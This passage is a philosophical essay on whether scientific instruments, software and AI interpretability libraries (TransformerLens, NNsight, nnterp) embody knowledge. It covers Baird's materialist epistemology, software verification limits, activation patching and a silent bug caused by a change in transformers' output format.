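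Pritchard also considers whether a research team can know something that none of its members knows individually, which he calls distributed knowledge. If it can, the people who made the team's instruments would belong to the group that has the knowledge. He doesn't decide whether distributed knowledge exists, but he thinks anyone who believes in it has to show why kinds of individual knowledge can't explain the same cases.

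### Readings need readers

Pitt complains that Baird moves instruments into Popper's World 3 by fiat. As Pitt understands him, Baird puts them there because they produce knowledge, as models produce representations and measuring instruments produce measurements. Pitt replies that it takes a human being to recognise something as a representation or a measurement. A metalworker who knows what moves a needle can tell from a reading of 0.2 how much calcium is in an alloy, while a visitor sees only a needle next to a number. Pitt says that instruments "do not speak for themselves", and proposes that what people do with them turns them into knowledge.

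Pitt makes the same point about theories. Newton's equations explain nothing to someone who can't apply them. *Technological Understanding* makes a similar comparison. It starts from the philosopher Henk de Regt's view that scientists understand something only if they can use a theory of it, and looks for a matching skill in the people who design and use technology. If theories and instruments both need skilled people, Pitt's argument gives no reason to count theories as knowledge but not instruments. He more or less accepts this, since he isn't convinced that he and Baird disagree, and he says Baird's book has persuaded him that instruments have a serious "epistemological dimension". He still thinks Baird's theory of knowledge needs more work.

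Pitt is right that an instrument isn't knowledge just because it produces knowledge. But Baird's argument from function doesn't depend on claiming otherwise, because he compares what people can do with a working instrument to what they can do with a truth.

The argument from function has a different weakness, which shows up when an instrument works dependably but misleads its users. Borck recounts Baird's final chapter, on medical imaging. Hardly any doctors know the technical details of magnetic resonance scanners, yet many medical decisions depend on the images, and this has repeatedly led to serious misdiagnoses. For a time, one company offered a display option that calculated the images with a method experts now know distorts them. Doctors had apparently got so used to the distorted images that the company expected the option to help sales.

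A display like that can pass Baird's thin test of function because it can turn the same scan into the same picture every time. Baird could fairly answer that it fails his ideal of objectivity, since the doctors' habits had taken priority over the patient's body. But to apply that ideal, somebody has to check the picture's accuracy against the body. So function can't entirely replace truth for an instrument that represents something.

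Nordmann (2012), in *Another Parting of the Ways*, comes closer to Baird. He describes fields such as pharmacy and nanotechnology, where researchers mainly want to control a phenomenon, and says that reliable performance there is at least as good a sign of truth as an inference from evidence. This seems right when the job is to make something happen. If a motor turns, its maker has succeeded, whatever he thinks about why it turns. But an instrument meant to report on something else can perform reliably for years and still be wrong.

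### Do spiders' webs hold knowledge?

If knowledge doesn't require a believer, it is also hard to say which things hold it. Popper held that a book contains knowledge if someone could in principle understand it. Many other objects would pass the same test. An entomologist can learn about flying insects from a spider's web, and Newton learned about gravity from the motions of the planets. The web also catches insects dependably, and the solar system pairs dates with planetary positions more dependably than most machines work. Baird himself raises both cases.

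Baird is more willing to accept these odd cases than most of his readers will be. He prefers this to working out what makers intended, though he admits the preference may be peculiar. His fallback is the craft requirement, which he calls the "least problematic" option. He doesn't find it entirely satisfactory, because what makers believe and what ends up in their objects can be so different that they have no common measure.

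It is also hard to say why craft should matter. Baird says the fact that Davenport made the motor reassures us that "he knew what he was doing." If that is the reason, the motor counts as knowledge because of what was in Davenport's mind, and Baird has brought back the knower he wanted to do without. If the maker's mind is irrelevant, craft looks like an arbitrary requirement. Spiders' webs also came about through the elimination of failures, over many generations, and Popper compared theories with webs for much the same reason.

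A defender might instead draw the line at what the scientific community maintains, which is how Charbonneau summarizes Baird's objective knowledge. Scientists test, correct and pass on their instruments, but not webs or the solar system. But an instrument's status would then depend on what people do with it, which is Pitt's position. Davenport's motor would also not have counted as a contribution until a community took it up, whereas Baird thinks it was one as soon as it ran.

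Even if we require craft, a paper clip still counts as containing knowledge, since somebody designed it and it holds paper together dependably. I think Baird can accept this. A person may know that there is a cup on the table, but no journal would print it. Writing a sentence that expresses knowledge doesn't by itself earn credit, and the same would be true of making an object that contains it. A hiring committee that accepted everything Baird says would still have to ask whether a particular instrument contained anything new and important.

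### Four claims about a tool

Somebody who says that a tool contributes to knowledge could mean any of four things, from the most modest to the boldest:

1. The tool helps people gain knowledge.
2. The tool records things that its makers knew and could state.
3. The tool holds working know-how that nobody has put into words.
4. The tool is itself knowledge, on a par with a theory.

Nobody disputes that the Dow spectrometer helped people gain knowledge, since the foundry used it to find out what was in thousands of samples. *The software space of science* (2026) defines scientific tools by this role, and says they enable the production of knowledge "rather than constituting that knowledge directly". The objections about belief, interpretation and spiders' webs don't affect the claim that instruments help in this way, but the claim is too weak to settle much, because a library's roof also helps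 people gain knowledge.

The spectrometer also recorded things its makers knew. They put each tube where the light from a particular element would fall, so anyone who understood the optics could measure the tubes' positions and work out the wavelengths. The historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger thinks many tools come about this way. *Technology in scientific practice* explains his distinction between an "epistemic thing", which researchers are investigating without yet knowing quite what it is, and a technological thing, which they understand well enough to use routinely. Radioactive amino acids, which biologists use to trace chemical processes in cells, are one example of a technological thing. Rheinberger calls such things "reified theorems", which embody what people take for granted at a particular time.

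A record can hold knowledge without believing anything, because its makers had the beliefs, just as the author of a notebook does. A spider's web isn't a record in this sense, since the spider had nothing it could state. Someone has to interpret the record, as Pitt would point out, but that is true of everything in a library. A more practical worry is that the record may be wrong. The distorted scanner images came from a method that somebody had written into the machine, and doctors who didn't know the details couldn't easily notice the fault.

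It is harder to show that a tool holds know-how that nobody has put into words. Davenport's motor is the best case. One reasonable test is whether a competent stranger could learn from the object how to produce its effect, without help from its maker. People who study the design of information systems think this kind of learning happens. *A Process for Reviewing Design Science Research Papers to Enhance Content Knowledge* (2024) quotes Gregor and Jones (2007), who wrote that people can extract theory from artefacts by observing them and drawing inferences.

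The belief objection matters here only if we insist that the motor itself contains the know-how. We can say instead that Davenport had the know-how and that his motor allows others to acquire it. The craft requirement no longer looks arbitrary either, because we are now asking what a person worked out, and no person worked out the web. Pitt's argument is stronger against this claim than against the claim about records. If nobody can open a machine or study how it works, people can use its effect without learning how to produce it.

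All the objections apply to the claim that a tool is itself knowledge. Baird's best answer to the objection that knowledge needs a believer or an interpreter is that printed theories have the same problem. This is a good defence of treating instruments and theories as equals, but it doesn't show that either is knowledge without people. I don't think he has an equally good answer to the objection that a spider's web would also count as knowledge, because every condition that excludes the web seems to bring people back in.

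We can credit someone for building a tool without deciding whether the tool itself holds knowledge. Design science, a kind of research that makes new artefacts to solve practical problems, already does this. *Validity in Design Science* (2025) counts many types of artefact as contributions, and says that design science differs from ordinary practice because it aims to develop knowledge about building them. But it defines a knowledge claim in the field as a proposition about an artefact. *A Process for Reviewing Design Science Research Papers to Enhance Content Knowledge* similarly separates the two, describing what researchers create as new knowledge plus one or more artefacts.

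A committee assessing a tool could ask what its makers learned by building it, and whether others can learn the same things from the tool or from what the makers wrote about it. A weekend script that repackages someone else's code would do badly, because its author probably learned very little. A tool that is merely helpful may still deserve funding, as a library does, but helpfulness is a weaker reason to call the work research.

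Davenport is a difficult case for any rule that requires a proposition, because on Baird's account he couldn't have supplied one. A reviewer willing to take the motor apart might have been able to write one for him and then give him the credit.

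## Does the argument still work when the instrument is software?

Baird based his argument on objects made of wire, glass and iron, and he calls his position a "materialist epistemology", or materialist theory of knowledge. The instruments of AI safety research are mostly programs. A programmer writes a program as text, called source code, and a computer carries out its instructions. People write programs the way they write theories and use them the way they use spectrometers, so it isn't obvious which a program resembles more.

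### The case that code is only text

The usual view is easier to defend for software than for Davenport's motor. The motor was a problem for that view because Davenport, on Baird's account, couldn't put what he understood into words. Programmers write down what they understand in a formal language that other programmers can read. Baird complained that philosophers overlook knowledge that doesn't come as text, but if a program is text, perhaps they haven't overlooked the knowledge in it.

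Source code differs from a theory in that it consists mostly of instructions. An instruction such as "Add up the readings and divide by the number of readings" is neither true nor false. But recipes are also instructions, and explaining them doesn't require a new theory of knowledge, because the cook knew how to make the dish and wrote down the steps. On this view, a safety tool records what its makers could state, which is a much more modest claim than Baird's.

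Copying seems to support the same conclusion. Dow's engineers had to test photomultiplier tubes one at a time, whereas anyone can copy a program exactly, for almost nothing. This helps software meet Baird's ideal of detachment, since people can use a program far from where it was written. It also means that no particular copy matters. When the company scrapped its early spectrophotometer, something may have been lost for good, but a researcher who deletes TransformerLens from her laptop can download it again. In this respect a program is like a theorem, which survives the loss of any one printed proof. The pattern that all the copies share is what matters, and "thing" seems an odd word for it.

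Software also does badly on Baird's ideal of longevity. A program depends on other programs, including the operating system, its libraries, and often a compiler, which translates source code into instructions the processor can carry out. Any of these can change while the program itself stays the same. Hocquet, Wieber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software in science is ubiquitous yet overlooked* that switching to a different compiler can change the results of a calculation unpredictably. A spectrometer wears out, but it doesn't usually go wrong because a manufacturer has redesigned one of its components. A programmer can still read source code that no longer runs, which suggests that the text of a program outlasts its ability to work.

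### What the text leaves out

Suppose ten sensors measure the temperature of a room. Nine of them read 20 degrees and the tenth sends nothing. A program that skips the blank gives an average of 20, and a program that counts the blank as zero gives 18. A paper would probably report only that the readings were averaged, and the formula for an average doesn't mention blanks. The program therefore contains a decision about broken sensors that isn't written down anywhere else, and the programmer may have made it without thinking about blanks, by accepting the programming language's default.

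Decisions like this one can affect a whole field. Hocquet and colleagues describe an analysis of models of nerve cell networks, which found that researchers had interpreted the basic idea of how cells connect in several ways. For example, an instruction to connect each cell to ten others at random doesn't specify whether two cells may be connected twice. Simulation packages handle such details differently, so researchers who choose a package also choose a theory of connectivity, whether or not they realise it.

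In *Code and Concepts*, the philosopher Gabriele Gramelsberger, Wenz and colleagues (2026) say that a formula is not identical with its implementation in code. Computers calculate in steps, so programmers often have to replace an equation that describes continuous change with an approximation. In complicated cases, it may not be clear that the approximation still expresses the original theory. Programmers then make further changes for practical reasons, perhaps to make the program run faster, and these can unintentionally alter the scientific content. The paper suggests that code could give rise to new concepts that neither the programmer nor the scientist consciously thought up.

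To look for such concepts, the group built a tool called GICAT, which draws diagrams of how the parts of a program relate to one another. They tried it on xgaltool, a program that searches a catalogue of about 800,000 galaxies for double peaks in an emission line, a sign that two galaxies are merging. An emission line is a bright line of the kind that Dow's spectrometer measured, and a textbook explains it as the result of electrons in the gas dropping to a lower energy. In xgaltool, "emission line" names a set of calculations, some of which use a line to work out the chemical make-up of the gas. Another part of the program combines these calculations with ones for how fast a galaxy forms stars.

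This shows where the concept appears in the program and what astronomers use it for, but not that the concept has changed, because an astronomer could accept both the textbook definition and every calculation in xgaltool without contradiction. The idea that code can produce new concepts is still only a suggestion, though the group offers a precedent from mathematics. Physicists took the idea of a point mass, an object with mass but no size, from an interpretation of Newton's equations.

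A critic can still say that all these decisions are in the text, even if only in the text of a library that the program calls. That is true of the blank reading, which someone patient enough could trace to a line of code and describe in a sentence. But a physicist could also have taken Davenport's motor apart and described it. Being able to get a statement from an object afterwards doesn't mean that its maker had already stated it.

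### Alvarado: simulations as instruments

Philosophers have argued for decades about computer simulations, a kind of scientific software that imitates another system, such as a storm, by calculating its state step by step. Some treat simulations as an extension of mathematics, because they solve equations. Others treat them as a kind of experiment, because researchers change the starting conditions and see what happens. In *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, Alvarado (2020) argues that they are instruments rather than mathematics or experiments.

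Ramón Alvarado separates simulations from mathematics for a reason close to the one in *Code and Concepts*. Equations change so much on the way to becoming a working simulation that the result needs its own tests, even when we know the equations are right. He adds that if a simulation were identical to its equations, nobody would need the simulation. He separates simulations from experiments because researchers use simulations to carry out experiments, as astronomers use telescopes to observe. He concludes that a simulation is a technical artifact, an object somebody designed to do a job. To describe one properly, we have to mention both what it is made of and what it is for.

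Some philosophers object that simulation is a practice, like medicine or engineering, rather than an instrument, because building a simulation takes many stages and people from several fields. Alvarado replies that the telescope was developed from the same sort of mix, so this standard would rule it out too.

Alvarado also tries to fit simulations into Baird's three kinds of instrument. Simulations represent things, as Watson and Crick's model did. It is harder to show that they measure things, because a thermometer touches the object it measures, while a simulation of a storm has no contact with the storm. Alvarado answers that only one component of a digital thermometer touches the object and the rest processes data, so simulations differ from thermometers only in degree. This is not very convincing, since a digital thermometer without its sensor doesn't measure anything.

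Safety tools face this difficulty less. The neural network under study is itself software, and an interpretability library reads its activations directly, whereas a storm simulation has no such contact with a storm. Alvarado's conclusion may therefore fit some safety tools better than it fits his own examples.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, substantially revised February 2026) calls Alvarado's view an outlier because it concentrates so narrowly on simulations as artifacts. It also quotes his 2023 definition of a simulation as an arrangement of "concrete computational devices". On this definition, the instrument is the machine running the code, and the source code is closer to a blueprint. That answers the complaint that software is only text, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to credit toolmakers, because the developers of a library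 don't build the computers it runs on. They would have to get credit for the design, which people can usually write down.

Software can also be called material in another sense. Leonardi points out in *Digital Materiality* that "material" can mean putting an idea into practice, as a law that gives women the vote puts into practice the idea that the sexes are equal. In this sense, a program that skips blank readings gives material form to a view about broken sensors, wherever it runs. But laws are texts too, so this sense doesn't separate programs from writing the way Baird separates motors from writing.

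Showing that software can be an instrument doesn't show that it is knowledge. Alvarado follows Baird in treating instruments as a separate source of knowledge, but a source of knowledge needn't itself be knowledge. He is also strict about which artifacts qualify as scientific instruments. A laboratory light switch doesn't qualify, because although it helps the scientists there, nobody designed it to meet scientific standards. He thinks a simulation qualifies only if its makers relied on strong theory and properly prepared data, and if evidence from the world supports its results. He says that trusting a simulation just because it has given no trouble so far is too much like consulting an oracle.

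### Too many paths to test

Supporting evidence may be harder to get for software than for a thermometer. John Symons, who chaired Alvarado's thesis committee, and Jack Horner have argued this in several papers. Their *Software intensive science* (2014) attributes the difference to the number of conditional instructions in programs, such as "if the reading is blank, skip it". Each one creates a branch, where the program can go either of two ways, and a complete route through the program is called a path.

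A program with one two-way branch has two possible paths. Each additional branch doubles the number, as long as the way the program goes at one branch doesn't settle the way it goes at another, so twenty branches give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths. *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019) gives the number of paths as 2 to the power M/N for a program of M lines with a two-way branch every N lines. For 1,000 lines with a branch every ten lines, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

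It is practical to test all of a million paths. *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* (Symons and Horner, 2016) puts the practical limit for testing every path at about 10⁸ paths, which a program would pass at its 27th independent branch. At one test a second, testing every path in the 1,000-line program would take about ten trillion times the age of the universe. Even that program is very short compared with the Linux operating system, which has at least a million lines.

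Scientists seldom test everything. They might take about a hundred readings from a simple thermometer and use statistics to estimate how large its errors usually are. Symons and Horner argue that we can't count on this method for software. It assumes that errors follow some probability distribution, and a large program may contain a stretch of code whose errors don't follow one. If the sample misses that stretch, the results won't reveal the mistake. For example, a program might give the right answer on every path except one, where its answer is absurd, whereas a thermometer that is accurate at 20 degrees and at 21 is very unlikely to be wildly wrong at 20.5.

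Running the software for a long time and recording its failures helps, but ordinary use covers only a tiny fraction of the possible paths through the code. Symons and Horner accept that automated proofs about programs have had impressive practical results, but they argue that no method can completely verify software that does arithmetic, which includes almost all scientific software.

They also accept that probably nobody who checks software expects to verify it completely. Programmers rely on faults being simpler than the worst case. If every fault in the program with 20 branches comes from a single branch going a particular way, two runs will expose them all, one taking the first way at every branch and the other taking the second. If faults come from pairs of branches, there are 760 combinations to cover, but one run can cover many of them at once. Only a fault that needs a long and particular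 combination of choices is likely to go undetected. Good programmers try to make such faults rare by dividing a program into parts that affect each other as little as possible.

*Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* makes this argument against philosophers who think that complex simulations are bound to be impenetrable. It attributes the problem to modellers not using sound software engineering. It also describes Li and colleagues' study of a large commercial system over 17 years, in which a fifth of the components contained 80% of the faults that involved more than one component. Engineers can learn about and look for errors that cluster like this, even if they can never list them all.

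The number of possible paths through a program matters to Baird's thesis because his standard for an instrument is a dependable link between inputs and outputs. The Dow spectrometer earned its reputation on thousands of samples of much the same alloy in one foundry, whereas people run a popular software library on inputs its authors never imagined. The library may well be dependable on those inputs, but its record on other inputs is weak evidence that it is.

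The count also weakens the claim that a program is only text. If nobody can work out everything a program will do from its source code, then the programmer didn't state all of it by writing the code. But the unforeseen behaviour includes the program's mistakes, so being unforeseen can't be what makes behaviour knowledge. A defender of Baird would have to say that the knowledge lies in the behaviour people have found they can depend on, which is only a small part of what a large program can do.

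### What has to stay the same

Reproducibility, in computing, means that someone else can run the same calculation and get the same result. Hocquet and Wieber (2021), in *Epistemic issues in computational reproducibility*, call it naive to expect total reproducibility from computers. They think discussions of the problem overlook software surprisingly often. Researchers who share their data and equations may still get different results if they run different versions of a program. Besides writing the code, somebody also has to maintain it, support its users, distribute it and decide what the licence allows.

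Alexandre Hocquet and Frédéric Wieber base their argument on disputes among chemists who use programs to model molecules. The history of one such program, Gaussian, shows why making all code open doesn't solve every problem. Gaussian began as freely available source code, and a company later formed to sell it. Buyers still get the source code so that they can see how the program works, but the company often forbids them to change it. If every laboratory adjusted its own copy, two chemists could both report results "from Gaussian" that came from different programs. Hocquet and Wieber list transparency, consistency, sustainability and inclusivity among the qualities that make software reproducible, and Gaussian's history suggests that more freedom for users can mean less consistency.

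Source code copies perfectly, but a result also depends on the version, the settings, the compiler and the surrounding libraries. Researchers can now package most of these together in a container, and tools such as Nix and Guix also record how the source code became a running program. These tools are not yet widely used, but they suggest that software can last longer if people work at it, which is much what Baird said about machines.

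Part of what makes software work isn't in any file. Hocquet and colleagues quote the historian Thomas Haigh, who says that software packages together code, practices, algorithms, intellectual property rights and "tacit knowledge", which people have without having put it into words. A maintainer may know, and tell anyone who asks, that one setting gives nonsense on small samples. If Haigh is right, the critic who calls software text has described only part of it. But this doesn't help Baird's thesis much either, because some of the missing knowledge is in the maintainers and goes with them when they leave.

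### When a language model writes the code

Baird counts an instrument as knowledge only if somebody crafted it, mainly to rule out spiders' webs. With software, it is becoming harder to say who did the crafting, because a programmer can now describe what she wants in ordinary English and a language model will write the code, run it, read the error messages and try again until it works.

Suppose a researcher asks a model for a program that averages the readings from her ten sensors. The model writes one that skips blank readings, which is a sensible choice but not one she made. She tries the program on some old data, gets the numbers she expects and starts using it.

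It may still be natural to say that the knowledge in the program is hers, since she chose the problem and judged the result, and Baird doesn't require makers to understand their instruments. But she did much less than Livingston and Saunderson, who didn't fully understand their instruments but handled the materials and found out by trial what worked. If the model also wrote the tests, she may have done little more than ask for the program. A researcher who spends months directing a model, rejecting its bad designs and rewriting its tests is much closer to Saunderson.

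Another possible answer is that the knowledge came from the people whose programs the model learned from. Many programmers before her had to decide what to do about missing readings, and the model probably learned to skip them from their code. In that case the program is a machine-assembled record of their knowledge. This answer works best for routine code, and less well when the model combines familiar methods into something none of those programmers had thought of.

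The model could also be the maker. Alvarado draws on the philosopher Peter Kroes, who ties technical artifacts to human intentions, but Alvarado notes that we can easily imagine another kind of agent intending to make something and making it. Whether language models have intentions is disputed. Someone who denies that they do could appeal to the process instead, since the model tried solutions and eliminated the ones that failed, as Popper's formula requires. But then the craft requirement would no longer exclude spiders' webs.

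The last possibility is that nobody has the knowledge yet, but somebody may gain it later by reading the program and learning a good way to handle broken sensors. Pitt could easily accept this, since he thinks it takes people to turn an instrument into knowledge. This is harder for Baird, who counted Davenport's motor as knowledge as soon as it ran. If he says the same of the researcher's program, he has to name the contributor or explain why there doesn't have to be one.

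Programs written by people raise a milder form of the same question. If Gramelsberger and colleagues are right that code can contain concepts nobody consciously put there, then some of what is in a handwritten library has no clear owner either, but we can usually ask its author about the rest.

The modest claim that a tool helps people gain knowledge still holds, since the sensors' average is equally useful whoever wrote the program. But who wrote it affects what a toolmaker can say she found out. If the researcher later reads the code, notices that it skips blanks, and works out that this is safe only when sensors fail at random, she has learned something about her instrument that she can explain to others. For example, if the sensors tend to fail when the room is hot, skipping the blanks makes the average too low.

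## What knowledge is there in an interpretability library?

Interpretability libraries are the safety tools most like the instruments Baird had in mind. They let a researcher change something inside a neural network while it is running and see what happens, much as Hacking's microscopists injected fluid into a cell and watched it. Researchers have also relied on the best-known libraries for several years, long enough to see how the libraries go wrong.

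### Recording, replacing and measuring

An interpretability library attaches small pieces of code, called hooks, at chosen points between or inside a model's layers. When the calculation reaches a hook, the hook can copy the activations there or replace them before the calculation continues.

Copying a model's activations doesn't by itself show how the model works. Suppose an activation is high whenever a text mentions a woman. The model might use it to choose between "he" and "she", or it might be a by-product that later layers don't use. *MURANO* (Makou, Böge et al., 2026) describes such evidence as only correlational until somebody intervenes. A standard way to intervene is activation patching. A researcher takes an activation from a run on one input, inserts it at the same place in a run on another input, and measures how the output changes.

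Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". A researcher writes a corrupted version of the prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so the sensible next word is "John". She measures the model's answer by subtracting its score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The difference might be 3.0 on the original prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one.

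While the model runs on the clean prompt, the library records the output of layer 16 at the last word. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, and this time the library replaces layer 16's output at the last word with the recorded numbers. The later layers carry on from there, and the measure comes to 2.0. The two prompts were 4.0 apart, and the patch closed 3.0 of the gap:

(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

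The patch restored 75% of the effect, so by layer 16 the activations at the last word carry most of the information the model needs to pick the right name. Patching each layer and each word in turn shows where that information first appears and how it moves.

Layer 17 might restore 80%, because it builds on what layer 16 passes to it. The percentages for different layers can add up to far more than 100, so the 75% isn't layer 16's share of the computation.

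The result also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the original numbers. Makou and colleagues reran a well-known experiment on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had identified three attention heads, components that move information from one word to another, as the ones that supply the right name. When Makou and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt, the score fell most for these three. But when they replaced the three outputs with average values, the score hardly changed, rising from 3.484 to 3.520. Perhaps other parts of the network made up for the loss.

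*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of methods for finding a model's circuits. Each paper's code tends to have one choice built in, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. The choice is a scientific judgement, but it looks like a default setting to the user, as skipping the blank sensor readings did.

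### Two designs

Researchers get most open models through transformers, a software library from the company Hugging Face. It contains separate code for each kind of model, written to that model's own conventions. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes two ways toolmakers have dealt with this variety.

The original TransformerLens rewrote every model it supported in one common form, with the same names for the same parts, so a researcher could write an experiment once and run it on any of them. But somebody had to rewrite each new kind of model by hand, and the copy could differ numerically from the original.

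TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives an example. Mixtral, an open model, contains several sub-networks called experts and picks a few of them for each word. If two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding error can make TransformerLens' copy of the model pick a different one from the original. The outputs then differ by far more than the rounding error. When the developers ran Mixtral at reduced numerical precision, the errors in its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is negligible next to a result such as 3.0, but it could change the outcome when two words have almost the same score.

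Small differences between a model and its copy can come from rounding or from a mistake in the copy. TransformerLens gives its contributors a simple way to tell which, by running both versions again with far more decimal places. If the difference shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, it was rounding, and if it stays the same size, the copy has a bug.

NNsight instead wraps the original code without changing it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researcher writes her changes inside a marked block of a program. NNsight first collects these changes into a graph of operations, then weaves that graph into the model's own calculation. In the paper's example, setting three neurons in the middle of a Llama model to a high value makes it produce "lie" instead of "truth". This takes three lines of code with NNsight, compared with six using ordinary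 hooks.

NNsight users get exactly the behaviour of the original model, but they also get its naming. The layers are at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.layers` in Llama, so an experiment written for one fails on the other. Changes to Hugging Face's code also affect experiments directly.

TransformerLens has since adopted the wrapping design too. In *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), Jonah Larson, the library's main maintainer since February 2026, says that adding new models had been the project's biggest difficulty. Support lagged behind the models people wanted to study, and any difference from Hugging Face's version was a hidden source of bugs. Since April 2026, the library has kept the Hugging Face code and added an adapter for each kind of model, which maps that model's parts onto a common set. It now supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families when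 version 2.0 came out.

The old library rearranged a model's weights, the settings it learns in training, to make them easier to analyse. The new one does this only if the user asks. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, any analysis that relies on the rearranged weights needs an extra line of code. A researcher who misses this could run the same analysis on the same model and get different numbers.

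### What nnterp adds

Clément Dumas built nnterp, described in a November 2025 paper, as a thin wrapper around NNsight. It keeps the Hugging Face code but gives the parts the same names in every model, so `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the output of layer 5 in both GPT-2 and Llama. It works with more than 50 models. Dumas concludes that a tool can preserve exact behaviour and still use consistent names.

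It also runs a set of tests each time someone loads a model:

1. The outputs of the model's parts have the expected shape.
2. The attention probabilities, which give how much each word draws on each of the others, add up to 1.
3. Changing an activation changes the model's output.
4. Skipping a layer preserves causality in the model.

nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* adds that the attention test runs only if the user has asked for attention probabilities. The software also warns users if nobody has run its tests on their versions of NNsight and transformers.

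Dumas calls these tests sanity checks rather than proofs of correctness. For example, a model may alter its attention probabilities after nnterp reads them. The values nnterp read would still add up to 1 and pass the test, but they would not be the ones the model used.

### The line of code that still ran

Dumas gives an example of why such tests are useful. Starting with version 4.54 of transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned their activations as a tensor instead of a tuple. He says this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

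A layer's activations form a tensor, which is a grid of numbers. Its three dimensions are the prompts, the words in each prompt, and the numbers for each word. Before the change, a layer returned this tensor as the first item in a tuple, which is an ordered group of one or more items. Most of these experiments are written in Python, where `[0]` means "the first item", so researchers wrote `layer.output[0]` to get the tensor.

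After the change there was no packet, but `[0]` was still valid code, so the line instead returned the first item of the grid, which is the part that belongs to the first prompt.

Suppose that the researcher with the Mary and John prompts wrote her patching code before version 4.54. Her prompt has 14 pieces, counting the comma, and the model computes 4,096 numbers for each. To get the numbers at the last word, she wrote `layer.output[0][:, -1]`, where the final part means "from every row, take the last entry". This is what each part of the line gives her under the two versions:

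| Code | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `layer.output` | a packet holding a 1 × 14 × 4,096 grid | a 1 × 14 × 4,096 grid |
| `layer.output[0]` | the 1 × 14 × 4,096 grid | a 14 × 4,096 grid |
| `layer.output[0][:, -1]` | all 4,096 numbers for the last word | one number from each of the 14 words |

She uses the same line to record from the clean prompt and to write into the corrupted one. Under the new version, it records 14 numbers and writes them into 14 places, so the program finishes without an error. But the patch changes only one of the 4,096 numbers at each word, so the measure probably stays close to −1.0. She finds that layer 16 restores almost none of the effect, when she should have found that it restores 75%. This looks like an ordinary negative result, so she has no obvious reason to doubt it.

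If she had written `[:, -1, :]`, which meant the same thing before the change, the program would have stopped with an error, because the instruction refers to three dimensions and the new grid has only two. An experiment that adds something to the activations of 100 prompts at once could go wrong more subtly, changing only the first prompt and making the average effect about a hundred times too small.

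Code that handled the layers in another way failed with a visible error. *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026) repairs an NVIDIA example program that crashed because a custom layer still returned a packet when the surrounding code expected a grid. Sbhavani dates the change to version 4.57, later than Dumas does.

Dumas says that nnterp's tests caught the change the day it came out. Its `layers_output` also returns the grid whether or not there is a packet around it, so experiments that use it work as before. This is his account of his own tool, and he doesn't name any study that went wrong, so we can't tell from it how many published results are affected. The mechanism is easy to confirm from the rules of Python.

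NNsight's own service had a similar problem. David Bau reported in *Batch Dimension Inconsistency Between Local and Remote Execution* that the same code returned a three-dimensional grid when run on the user's computer and a two-dimensional one when run remotely.

### Models too large for most laboratories

NNsight can run experiments remotely because many open models are too big for a researcher's own machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that most studied models far weaker than the best available. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They mention a model with 530 billion parameters that needs a terabyte of GPU memory. Even a laboratory with that much hardware has to split the model across many machines before starting an experiment.

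The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that keeps large open models loaded. NNsight turns a researcher's experiment into a file and sends it to NDIF, which runs the model with her changes and returns the results she asked to keep. Several researchers can use the same copy of a model at once. The service needs a model's parameters, so it can't run models whose parameters companies keep secret.

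Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *eDIF*, tested whether others could set up the same kind of service in Europe. They installed the NDIF software on eight graphics processors at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences and invited 16 researchers from seven countries to use it for about six weeks. By late June 2025, daily requests had peaked at more than 700, and activation patching was among the most used features. The researchers rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. They also ran into slow downloads and occasional freezes, and models spread over several processors sometimes crashed. The pilot was small, and its users had applied to take part, but it shows that people who hadn't built the software could install it elsewhere and get work done with it.

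Other groups have built toolkits on top of the libraries. Murano, which Makou and colleagues describe, lets a researcher combine steps such as recording activations, patching them and scoring the result. It relies on nnterp, which relies on NNsight, which relies on transformers. CircuitKIT, from Seth and colleagues, offers thirteen methods for finding the circuit behind a behaviour and six ways of checking it, all built on TransformerLens.

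### The library and the five ideals

These libraries do well on detachment. Murano and CircuitKIT build on other people's libraries, so their developers didn't need to work out how to reach inside each model. A researcher in Ansbach can patch a model with code written in Boston without knowing how the code finds the right layer.

Efficacy is harder to measure, because a wrong result may come from the library, the data or the original study. Makou and colleagues tried Murano on two published experiments. On GPT-2 small, it recovered the three heads that supply the name and two others that work against it, although another reported effect appeared in only two of the three heads. The second experiment adds a direction to a Llama model's activations to make it treat false statements as true, and subtracts the direction to make it treat true statements as false. The team got 0.88 and 0.98, against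 the original 0.85 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the change closes the whole gap between true and false statements. When they trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones, the accuracy differed from the published figures by up to 10.53 percentage points. The toolkit is good enough to find the main effects, but a researcher who needs exact numbers would have to find out where the differences come from.

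For a library, connection means that a request such as "replace the last word's activations at layer 16" makes exactly that change in the model. The switch from tuples to tensors broke this link while the software kept running, just as moving the tubes in Dow's spectrometer without changing the labels on the dials would have made the labels wrong.

The faulty line, like the distorted scanner display, would still have passed Baird's thin test of function, because `layer.output[0][:, -1]` always gave the same output for the same input.

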